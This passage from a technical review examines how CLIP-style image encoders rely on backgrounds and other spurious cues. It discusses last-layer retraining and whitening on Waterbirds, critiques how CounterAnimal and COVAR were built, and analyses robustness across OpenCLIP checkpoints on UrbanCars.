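A separate experiment suggests why such a small change is enough. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds, and it scored 38.4% on the worst group. When they tested the same network, with its final layer unchanged, on birds against plain grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on that test. The first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the background usually had more influence on its predictions.

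Zaazou and Thomas applied DFR to frozen CLIP and SigLIP 2 embeddings. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, and includes automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a related method that needs fewer group labels.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Ordinary probe | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 61.6 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 47.2 | 57.1 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
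| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 50.9 | 67.4 | 91.3 | 92.2 |

Replacing the prompts with a better set of linear weights raises the CLIP ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy by 40 points without changing the image encoder. The embeddings therefore already contain the information about the bird needed to avoid most of the zero-shot errors on the worst group. Zhang and Ré argued this in 2022, partly because small networks called adapters could do better than linear probes on the same embeddings.

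DFR needs images from the rare groups and someone to label them, so it does not show that anyone could have found these weights from the biased training set. It also requires knowing which feature is spurious, because that feature defines the groups. When the correlation is 100%, the smallest group has no images and the balanced set is empty, so Zaazou and Thomas leave out DFR and AFR at that setting.

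AFR replaces the group labels with a guess based on errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, first train an ordinary classifier, then retrain its last layer on withheld images with the weights

$$
\mu_i\ \propto\ \beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma p_i}
$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first classifier gave to the correct class and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of images in that class. With $\gamma=4$, an image at $p_i=0.2$ counts about 20 times as much as an image of the same class at $p_i=0.95$. On Waterbirds the badly predicted images are mostly the mismatched birds, so the weighted groups become more even. AFR still needs some of these birds to exist, and it usually needs a few group labels for choosing $\gamma$.

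Not every task is this easy to solve from the embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas built a gender-classification test by pasting people from the COCO photo collection onto stereotyped backgrounds, such as kitchens for women and construction sites for men. At 95% correlation between gender and background, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 23.4% to 66.8% for CLIP and from 32.3% to 71.4% for SigLIP 2. About three in ten people in the worst group were still misclassified. An automatic tool assigned the gender labels, so some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

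### Why an ordinary probe favours the background

With a 95% correlation, the ordinary probe does see some mismatched birds, and using the bird would classify them correctly. Holstege and colleagues explain its preference for the background by the scale of the features. Suppose that some linear classifier can get every training image right, which is common when embeddings have hundreds of entries. As its penalty on squared weights shrinks towards zero, logistic regression then approaches the max-margin classifier:

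$$
\min_{w}\ \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i
$$

Here $x_i$ is an embedding minus the average embedding. The rule picks the shortest weight vector that classifies every training image correctly with a margin. A feature with large values can meet the constraint with a small weight, so the rule favours it.

Whitening makes this preference explicit. Let $u_k$ be the principal directions of the embeddings (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix), and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along each one. Whitening rescales every direction to a variance of 1:

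$$
z_k=\frac{u_k\cdot x}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}},\qquad v_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\;u_k\cdot w
$$

The scores stay the same, because $v\cdot z=w\cdot x$, but the quantity to minimise becomes

$$
\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}
$$

The max-margin rule thus penalizes the probe less for using directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. If the background produces more variation than the bird, using the background carries a smaller penalty.

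The two-entry embedding from earlier gives concrete numbers. Let the bird entry be ±1 and the background entry ±5, and let them agree on 90% of the training images, with both classes equally common. The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\4&25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_1\approx 25.6,\quad \lambda_2\approx 0.35
$$

The first direction is nearly parallel to the background axis. One unit of $v^2$ carries a penalty of $1/25.6\approx0.04$ along this first direction and $1/0.35\approx2.85$ along the other, which is about 73 times as large.

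Holstege and colleagues show that the same penalty appears in logistic regression with a fixed penalty $\tau\|w\|^2$. Solving the example with $\tau=0.1$ gives the scores below, where a positive score means a correct answer. Standardising, a common alternative to whitening, scales each entry to a variance of 1 but keeps the correlation between entries.

| Training data | Score from the bird | Score from a matching background | Total, matching | Total, mismatched |
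|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 1.56 | 2.31 | −0.80 |
| Standardised | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| Whitened | 1.18 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Original, with groups balanced | 1.18 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

On the original data, the probe gets every mismatched bird wrong. Whitening and DFR-style group balancing each remove the background's influence completely. Whitening works here because the penalty becomes $\tau$ times the average squared score. Using the background would give the matching birds needlessly high scores, so it no longer reduces the overall objective.

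This example is easier than real data. Here, if $\tau$ shrank to zero, even the probe on the original data would end up using only the bird entry, because it separates the classes perfectly. A probe on real embeddings can instead use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions through incidental details. Waterbirds has only 240 exceptions in its training set, and CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries that the probe can use to memorise them.

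Holstege and colleagues reproduce this behaviour in simulations by adding many entries of random noise. They also prove that, in the limit of large samples with more noise entries than training points, the max-margin classifier on whitened data puts most of its weight on the core feature. With the settings of their simulation, the formulas give a contribution to a typical score of about 0.97 for the core feature and about 0.02 for the spurious feature.

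Their benchmark tests used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels or captions, rather than CLIP. They fine-tuned both encoders on the biased datasets before training the probes. With the ResNet-50, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over no preprocessing. It beat standardising by 23.6 points, so standardising did about ten points worse than no preprocessing. In the invented example, the background has its own entry in the embedding. A real encoder spreads the background over many entries, so rescaling each entry separately doesn't isolate it.

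Whitening also helped on CelebA, although standardising did about as well with the DINO model. Whitening improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds too, but their gains on CelebA were not statistically significant. The Waterbirds validation set in those tests had only 13 waterbirds on land, so balancing it would leave DFR with 52 images instead of the usual 532.

Whitening is a promising option for a frozen CLIP encoder and takes little compute, but these experiments did not include it. It uses no group labels, but it assumes that the spurious feature has the larger variance. If the bird varied more than the background, whitening would remove an advantage that the probe should keep. Whitening can also magnify noise in directions with almost no variance, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances before dividing by them.

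### Whether a decodable feature is a clean one

High accuracy after group-balanced retraining is evidence about what an encoder represents, because retraining does not always achieve it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, a balanced probe could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. A balanced probe on CLIP's embeddings does reach high accuracy on Waterbirds, so the embeddings contain information about the bird that predicts its class on both backgrounds.

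That does not mean the embeddings are free of the background. In the two-entry example, the background entry is five times as large as the bird entry, yet a balanced probe is 100% accurate because the two are separate enough for a linear classifier to ignore the background.

The background remains prominent in CLIP's embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas swapped the backgrounds behind the same birds and divided the shift in the average embedding by the spread among the images. This ratio was 30.4 for CLIP and 36.8 for SigLIP 2, and it fell to 2.2 and 2.5 after they retrained the encoders to ignore backgrounds. The absolute values depend on how one measures the spread, but the reduction is more than tenfold for both models.

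On UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings of two images with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584, so the background affects the embedding almost as much as the class does. Of all pairs of cars from different classes, 18% shared a background or a nearby object, compared with 95% of the 986 most similar pairs.

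They trained a linear map on such pairs to push similar images of different classes apart and pull dissimilar images of the same class together. An ordinary probe on the transformed embeddings scored 81.2% on the worst group, up from 38.7%, without any labels for the background or object. A linear map adds no information, so the cars must already have been decodable from the original embeddings.

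Balancing the groups also does not establish which feature the probe decodes. It removes the correlation between the class and the feature that defines the groups, but the probe can still use any other cue. If an engineer balanced UrbanCars by scenery alone, the probe could still use the object beside the car. Balancing CelebA by gender does not ensure that the probe uses hair colour, since styling or make-up could also correlate with blond hair within each gender. "The core feature is decodable" therefore means only that some feature predicts the class equally well in all the groups tested.

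When a probe has low accuracy, the feature may still exist earlier in the encoder, or the final embedding may hold it in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the classifier on features from all layers.

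Training an ordinary probe at 100% correlation is a stricter test of whether the embedding is free of background information. If it were, the probe would have to use the bird, however misleading its training set was. CLIP fell far short of this standard, scoring 24.5%, but came close after retraining made its encoder ignore backgrounds. An ordinary probe trained on the same fully correlated data then scored 91.8%.

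## Testing on animals photographed against unusual backgrounds

Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, and there are only two classes, so a low score may not carry over to real photographs. CounterAnimal uses ordinary wildlife photographs and a thousand classes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it to find backgrounds that mislead CLIP, and describe it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. CLIP's accuracy falls sharply when an animal appears against an unusual background. They also conclude that CLIP is less robust to such backgrounds than classifiers trained on ImageNet, but this conclusion depends heavily on how they chose the photographs.

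### How Wang and colleagues built the test

The construction had four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings of wildlife, for animal names from the ImageNet class list, and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They looked through the photographs and threw out those that showed the wrong animal, had corrupted pixels, contained more than one class, or showed an animal that was mostly hidden or too small.
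3. They labelled each remaining photograph with one of 14 backgrounds, such as water, snow, grass, sky or "human" (an animal in someone's hand, for example), and dropped the ones they found hard to label.
4. They ran one CLIP checkpoint on the photographs, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web pairs. The prompt was "A photo of" plus the class name, and the model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. Its best background became the "easy" group and its worst became the "hard" group.

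This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The headline accuracies are averages over the 45 classes, so each animal counts equally regardless of how many photographs it has. The "drop" is easy accuracy minus hard accuracy.

The polar bear, which ImageNet lists as "ice bear", is the standard example. The CLIP model used for selection recognises 97.62% of the bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy is 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees. Each class contains few photographs, though. The published percentages for bears on grass are consistent with a group of 110 photographs, which would give a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points.

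### Results for CLIP and for ImageNet-trained models

Wang and colleagues tested 28 CLIP checkpoints and 15 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The table gives results for some of them, in per cent. DataComp and DFN are strictly filtered datasets of image-text pairs from the web.

| Architecture | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
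| ResNet-50 | CLIP, OpenAI | 64.02 | 40.70 | 23.32 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, DFN | 85.03 | 70.61 | 14.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37 | 56.12 | 17.25 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DataComp | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |
| ViT-H/14, 384-pixel images | CLIP, DFN | 90.23 | 83.67 | 6.56 |

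Every CLIP model does worse on the hard photographs, including the models that weren't used to select them. When a CLIP model and an ImageNet-trained model share an architecture, the ImageNet-trained model has the smaller drop. But the size of the drop varies among CLIP models. The DataComp ViT-L/14 loses only 9.39 points, and the largest DFN model loses 6.56, which is less than any of the ImageNet-trained models lose. Model size and training data quality account for much of this variation.

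Wang and colleagues infer from the comparison at equal architecture that CLIP relies more on these backgrounds than ImageNet models do. They also use a theorem and a synthetic experiment to argue that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection. The inference from the comparison depends on three assumptions, each of which has problems: that a larger drop in accuracy means heavier reliance on the background, that the choice of photographs doesn't favour either kind of model, and that the easy and hard photographs of an animal differ only in their backgrounds.

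### Whether a larger drop means more reliance

As with the Waterbirds groups, the same background effect lowers accuracy by fewer points when accuracy is already high. Suppose that the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that an unusual background lowers this difference by 0.4 for every model. A model with 73% accuracy on the easy photographs then loses about 15 points, one with 85% loses 11, and one with 95% loses 6.

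The drop in accuracy can make very weak models look robust, because they have little accuracy to lose. The smallest drop in Wang and colleagues' results, 0.01 points, is for a CLIP model that was trained on a tiny subset of DataComp and recognises almost none of the animals on either background.

ImageNet models have an advantage here because they were trained on labelled photographs of these classes. CLIP has to match each animal to its name, and it does this poorly for some names. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 correctly classifies about 18% of king snakes, whether they lie on earth or on grass. Its low accuracy on king snakes therefore has little to do with the background, but a model with such slim margins between classes will lose more accuracy wherever the background does have an effect.

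Comparing models with similar easy accuracy removes most of this advantage. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet-trained VGG-11 both score about 73% on the easy photographs and 56% on the hard ones. A straight line fitted to all 15 ImageNet models is

$$
\text{hard}\approx 1.49\times\text{easy}-52.7
$$

The 28 CLIP models fall 2.2 points below this line on average. The shortfall is largest among the five ViT-B/32 models, which share the architecture of the model used for selection. They average 6.6 points below the line, and the other 23 average 1.3.

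In their appendices, Wang and colleagues also report results that average over OpenAI's 80 templates instead of using a single prompt. With those prompts, the CLIP models lie 0.4 points above the line on average, so CLIP and ImageNet models with equal easy accuracy lose about the same amount.

In appendix F, Wang and colleagues respond to the concern about accuracy by repeating their analysis with "effective robustness", a measure of how far a model departs from the trend. They report that larger models and cleaner data still help. They also note that ImageNet models generally still have smaller drops with the 80 templates. That is true for models of the same architecture, but the comparison doesn't account for the difference in easy accuracy. Matching models on easy accuracy also has a drawback, since it often means comparing a modern CLIP network with an older ImageNet one.

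### Selecting photographs by one model's errors

A test built from one model's errors exaggerates that model's weakness. If a model recognises an animal 70% of the time on every background, and the test has 100 photographs of it on each of four backgrounds, the best and worst measured accuracies will differ by about nine points on average by chance alone. Most such animals would pass the five-point rule even though the background has no effect.

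Other models will show part of this false gap if the same photographs are difficult for them. Photographs that are difficult for one CLIP model are probably more likely to be difficult for another CLIP model trained on similar web data than for an ImageNet model, which would bias the comparison against CLIP. A drop of 30 points is too large to be due to chance, but selection can inflate it.

The results show signs of overfitting to the CLIP model used for selection, which has the largest drop of all 28 models. On beavers it loses 17 points when the background changes from water to grass, while a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data gains nine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have overfitted to the selecting model for beavers and hyenas. With the 80 prompt templates, that model's drop shrinks from 30.18 to 23.46 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the selection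 overfitted mainly to their prompt rather than to the checkpoint.

They reply mainly by rebuilding the test in appendix E, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for the selection, and call the new version CounterAnimal-I. The table shows easy and hard accuracy, and the drop between them, for three ViT-B/16 models on both versions.

| ViT-B/16 trained on | Selected by CLIP | Selected by an ImageNet model |
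|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 73.08 / 56.56 / 16.52 | 73.46 / 56.56 / 16.90 |
| CLIP, DFN | 85.03 / 70.61 / 14.42 | 83.39 / 68.75 / 14.64 |
| ImageNet | 84.97 / 74.98 / 9.99 | 85.06 / 66.64 / 18.42 |

(For OpenAI's model on CounterAnimal-I the paper prints a drop of 17.10, but its two accuracies differ by 16.90.)

When an ImageNet model picks the photographs, the order reverses, and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 has the largest drop of the three. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method works for any kind of model, and that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the reversal also means that the original test can't establish which kind of model relies on backgrounds more. The fairest comparison is between the DFN and ImageNet models, which have the same architecture and nearly the same easy accuracy. Averaged over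 the two versions, the DFN model drops 14.5 points and the ImageNet model drops 14.2.

One asymmetry still favours Wang and colleagues' view. When each model is tested on the version selected using the other kind of model, the DFN model loses 14.6 points and the ImageNet model loses 10.0. However, the two versions are not independent, because some animals have the same pair of backgrounds in both. Vultures, for example, appear against the sky and in trees.

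In Appendix E, Wang and colleagues also checked where the easy backgrounds come from. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs from the web, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest images, leaving out cartoons and unclear cases. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass.

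These counts support the idea that CLIP does best on the backgrounds it saw most often in training. They do not distinguish CLIP from ImageNet models, because ImageNet's photographs also come from the web, and most of its polar bears are presumably on snow too.

### Differences between the animals themselves

The easy and hard photographs show different individuals, and what an animal looks like often depends on where it is. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans, a kind of grouse, are white in winter and brown in summer, so photographs taken on snow and on grass differ in the animal's colour as well as the background. The selecting model's accuracy on Arctic foxes falls from 67% to 26%. Some of that fall may come from the model relying on white fur, which is a property of the animal and not the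 background.

Removing the background is a more direct way to test its effect. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) use a segmentation model to outline each object, paint everything else grey, crop to the object and classify the result. They report that masking significantly improves performance on all their benchmarks, including CounterAnimal. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the drop from the easy group to the hard group comes from the background. Measuring that would require comparing the two groups after masking. Any remaining gap would have to come from the animals or from how people photographed them.

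Later work has kept the original interpretation. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs to study methods of editing image embeddings, describes the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. That conclusion is justified, but the drop alone doesn't show how much the predictions depend on the background.

### Tracing an error to a region of the image

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, try to measure the background's part by finding out which region of each photograph produced the wrong answer. Their method works on vision transformers, which pass information between an image's patches through a mechanism called attention. The steps are:

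1. Group the patches into clusters with similar embeddings. For ViT-B/16 there are 196 patches, and the usual number of clusters is seven. One cluster might cover the bear's body and another the grass.
2. Block attention to all the patches in cluster $k$, so that the model cannot draw on them when it forms the image's embedding.
3. Measure how far the image's similarity to a class prompt falls. If the similarity is $s$ normally and $s_k$ with cluster $k$ blocked, the cluster's share of the importance is

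$$
w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}
$$

4. Colour each cluster by its share to make a map, and compare the map with an outline of the object from an automatic segmentation tool.

If blocking the bear lowers the similarity by 0.06, blocking the grass by 0.02 and blocking the sky by 0.01, the shares are 67%, 22% and 11%.

When CLIP misclassifies a photograph, Agarwal and colleagues compute the map for the class it predicted. If the map mainly overlaps the background, they call the error background-driven. Otherwise they give the names of the true and predicted classes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and ask whether the two look alike. If the answer is yes, they count the error as a confusion between similar classes.

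They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. The percentages have different denominators, so they are easy to misread. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Easy | Hard | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 32.1% | 46.6% | all photographs in the group |
| Background-driven errors | 6.23% | 7.26% | misclassified photographs in the group |
| Background-driven errors | 2.0% | 3.4% | all photographs in the group |

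Over the whole test, 60.4% of the errors are confusions between similar classes. Another third involve the foreground, but the two classes do not look alike. The 60.4% figure is larger than the error rate in either group, so it must be a share of the errors, and so must the background figures, which belong to the same breakdown. Taken at face value, background-driven errors account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates between the two groups, or about a tenth.

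Wang and colleagues' own figures also show that most mistakes are near misses. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gets 56.56% of the hard photographs right with its first choice, but the correct class is among its top five for 88.21%. Restricting the choice to the 20 classes most easily confused with each animal, instead of all 1,000, raises accuracy on these photographs by only about two points, which suggests that the model rarely mistakes an animal for something unrelated.

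### How the background can decide between similar animals

A confusion between similar animals can still be the background's doing. The background may tip a close decision even when most of the similarity to the chosen class comes from the animal. Suppose that a polar bear stands on grass and that the similarity splits neatly into two parts:

| Region | "Ice bear" | "Brown bear" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
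| Bear | 0.21 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

The model labels the image "brown bear", but would have been right without the grass. The method of Agarwal and colleagues would still classify the error as a confusion between similar animals, because the two classes look alike and a map for "brown bear" puts 87% of the importance (0.20 out of 0.23) on the bear. Their method explains only why the image resembles a brown bear. To explain why it resembles a brown bear more than a polar bear, the method would need to compute how much the difference between the two similarities falls when each cluster is blocked.

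The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention in every layer, but its supplement describes blocking it only in the final layer. Earlier layers mix information between patches, so by the final layer a patch on the bear may already carry information about the grass, and blocking the grass only in that layer would understate its influence. The segmentation prompt also uses the general term "foreground objects", so a hand holding a beetle may count as foreground, even though "human" is one of CounterAnimal's backgrounds.

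Agarwal and colleagues have good evidence that their maps find regions that matter to the model. Gradually replacing the pixels the maps ranked highest with noise reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet faster than replacing those ranked highest by seven competing methods. But that test measures which pixels support an answer, and a small contribution can still decide between two close answers.

Waterbirds is a useful comparison because its backgrounds have a known effect. According to the supplement, the background receives on average only 16% of the importance in the maps for Waterbirds images that CLIP misclassifies. Some of those errors come from a misplaced threshold, as described earlier, but others depend on the scene. A small share of importance on the background is therefore weak evidence that the background had no effect.

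### The same object on twenty backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a set of 33,000 edited images that vary the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture, and used the image-editing model Emu2 to place each object on 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a desert, a living room and a railway track. They used GPT-4o to help choose the classes and backgrounds for variety, so the selection did not depend on CLIP's errors.

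OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 52.2% on the edited images, a mean drop of 23.78 points from the original photographs. The drop was close to zero for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, and above 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams). Across the 18 CLIP and SigLIP models tested, accuracy on the edited images ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%.

COVAR can also be used to check the attribution method. The drop implies that the ViT-B/16 classified about 76% of the original photographs correctly, so its error rate doubled from 24% to 48%. At least half of the errors on the edited images therefore came from the editing. But according to the maps, only 15.6% of the errors are background-driven, and most of the others involve the foreground. Either the maps miss many errors that the new background caused, or the editing also changed the objects.

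Editing could well have changed the subjects, because Emu2 generates pixels and may not leave the subject intact even when instructed to. Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people to rate how well the edits preserved the main object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5, which rules out gross damage. But a rater can miss a change in the scales that distinguish a lizard from a related species. The classes with almost no drop are evidence against damage that affects every image equally, though objects with distinctive shapes would be easier to recognize after small changes than lizards and slugs.

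The wrong answers are clearer evidence of a background effect. On railway tracks, the model's most frequent predictions included "bullet train" and "freight car", which are not among the 33 classes. Mistaking one lizard for another would not produce those answers. The only other explanation is that Emu2 sometimes generated a train on the tracks.

The object's size in the picture also matters. Agarwal and colleagues extended the scenes outwards so that the object filled less of the picture. The ViT-B/16's accuracy fell to 25.0%, and the share of errors that the maps link to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but barely changed that share. CounterAnimal has few animals that appear small in the picture because its makers removed them during cleaning, so it may understate how much backgrounds affect CLIP on everyday photographs.

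### What a sound background test needs

A sound test shows the same object on several backgrounds. Otherwise, the effect of a fox's summer coat or a flamingo's pose can be mistaken for an effect of the grass or the sky. Natural photographs rarely come in such matched sets, but pairing species helps a little. Zaazou and Thomas do this with CounterAnimal. For instance, they train a classifier to tell ptarmigans from prairie chickens with each species on only one background, then include the opposite combinations in the test. Both species appear on each background, so neither always has the harder one. But the ptarmigan's plumage changes with the season, so its effect can still be confused with the background's.

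Dataset makers must also choose the classes and backgrounds independently of the models being compared. To find one model's worst cases, they can select on half of the photographs and report accuracy on the other half, which removes the part of the gap that is due to chance. This is not enough for a comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models, because the first half would still identify backgrounds on which one kind of model does badly. The makers could instead choose backgrounds by how rarely they occur with each animal in the wild, or make a separate selection with each kind of model and report both results, as appendix E makes possible.

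The last requirement is a causal check, which means changing the background of a photograph and seeing whether the answer changes. To keep editing artefacts out of the result, the experimenter should edit both versions. A polar bear on snow would get a new snowy background in one version and a grassy one in the other. With $n$ photographs, and with $c_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of the background is

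$$
\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i^{\text{usual}}-c_i^{\text{unusual}}\right)
$$

Any damage equally common in both versions cancels out. COVAR instead compares edited images with untouched originals, so its drop of 23.78 points includes the effect of the editing itself.

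## Choosing a checkpoint by size, training data and resolution

The models that lost the least accuracy on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds were large and trained on strictly filtered data. However, the biggest model with the best ImageNet score is not always the safest choice. When Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models, size and ImageNet score partly predicted robustness on a test with one spurious feature, but mostly failed to predict it on a test with two.

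### The 194 models and UrbanCars

Sarridis and colleagues tested every model in the OpenCLIP repository except two that needed too much computing power. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets contain between 13 million and 12.8 billion samples. Each model classified images zero-shot from ImageNet to test general ability, from CelebA to test the effect of a single spurious feature, and from UrbanCars to test the effect of two at once.

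Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object onto a background scene. In the training set, urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, usually appear in a setting such as an alley, next to an object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars, such as pickups and vans, usually appear on a forest or field road next to a farm animal. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch it in only 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of images for all eight combinations of car, background and object type.

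Two conflicting cues lower accuracy far more than one. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 98.5% accuracy when groups were weighted by their share of the training set. Its accuracy was 8 points lower where only the background conflicted with the car, 10 points lower where only the object did, and 61 points lower where both did. The paper's best method reached 94.1% on the worst group, so the cars themselves are easy enough to tell apart.

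### What the correlations show

Sarridis and colleagues summarise their results with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the models by, say, size and by accuracy, and compare the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation over $n$ models is

$$
\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

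| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size thus barely predicts worst-group performance on UrbanCars, and ImageNet accuracy predicts it only weakly. When ImageNet's 80 prompt templates replace the study's own prompts, the correlation on UrbanCars rises to 0.19 for model size and 0.49 for data size. Data size is still the stronger predictor, but these results don't support saying that model size has no relation to worst-group performance.

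Splitting UrbanCars by which cue conflicts with the car gives a more useful picture:

| Images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the nearby object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models handle a misleading background about as well as they use a helpful one, but the nearby object cancels most of their advantage. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models get better at using context. These figures fit that inference, although the correlation is still positive in every row.

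Much of the correlation with data size comes from the smallest datasets. Models trained on 13 million to 128 million samples average between 21% and 47% on the worst UrbanCars group, and some of them barely recognise anything. Among the 12 datasets in the study's summary with at least a billion samples, the rank correlation between a dataset's size and its models' average score is only about 0.1. Moving from a small dataset to a large one helps, but there is little evidence that moving from two billion pairs to ten billion helps further.

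### Comparing models that differ only in size

Larger models often have better training data too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of data. To isolate size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of checkpoints that shared a model family, training data, resolution and patch size but used vision transformers of different sizes. They compared each smaller model in a set with each larger one, 26 pairs in all. On average, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.56 points lower on the worst CelebA group and 4.22 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group.

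The average loss of 4.22 points is weak evidence that increasing model size does harm. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with one tie, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 24 points. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, the standard error of the average would be nearly 5 points.

The whole loss also comes from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whose nine pairs average −14.9 points. The other 17 pairs average +1.5, so size makes little difference for the other families on this test. At a resolution of 256 pixels, the base-size SigLIP 2 scores 82.4%, the "large" one 34.4% and the largest 50.4%, so anyone choosing a SigLIP 2 model has good reason to test the base size first.

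### How far to trust an UrbanCars score

The study's UrbanCars scores for twelve individually named models are all multiples of 0.8, which is how much one image changes the score in a group of 125. Most scores in the size comparison are too, and the exceptions look like averages over several checkpoints. Eight groups of 125 would make a test set of 1,000 images. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives a total of 500, which would match the group of 62 cars that Mertia and colleagues tested, so there may be two versions in use.

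For a group of 125 images and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{125}}\approx 0.045
$$

or 4.5 percentage points, which makes the margin of error about nine points either way. Near 85% it is about six. Taking the lowest of eight noisy figures also biases the result downwards: if a model's true accuracy were 80% in every group, its measured worst group would average about 75%. Two SigLIP checkpoints whose names differ only in an input size of 378 or 384 pixels score 81.6% and 86.4%. I.e. a gap of five points may mean nothing.

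Sampling error can't explain gaps of 30 or 40 points, but a misplaced threshold might, as on Waterbirds. If the prompts push every score towards "urban", accuracy on country cars falls even though the model doesn't rely more on the scenery.

The prompts make this more likely. They describe urban cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan" and country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup", but 13 of the country models are vans or minivans. The dataset also labels the convertible version of one Aston Martin a country car and the coupé an urban one. Reporting accuracy for all eight groups would help separate such errors from reliance on the cues. Li and colleagues also consider worst-group accuracy too narrow when there are two shortcuts, and report the drop in accuracy for each cue separately and for both together.

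### Whether curated data deserves the credit

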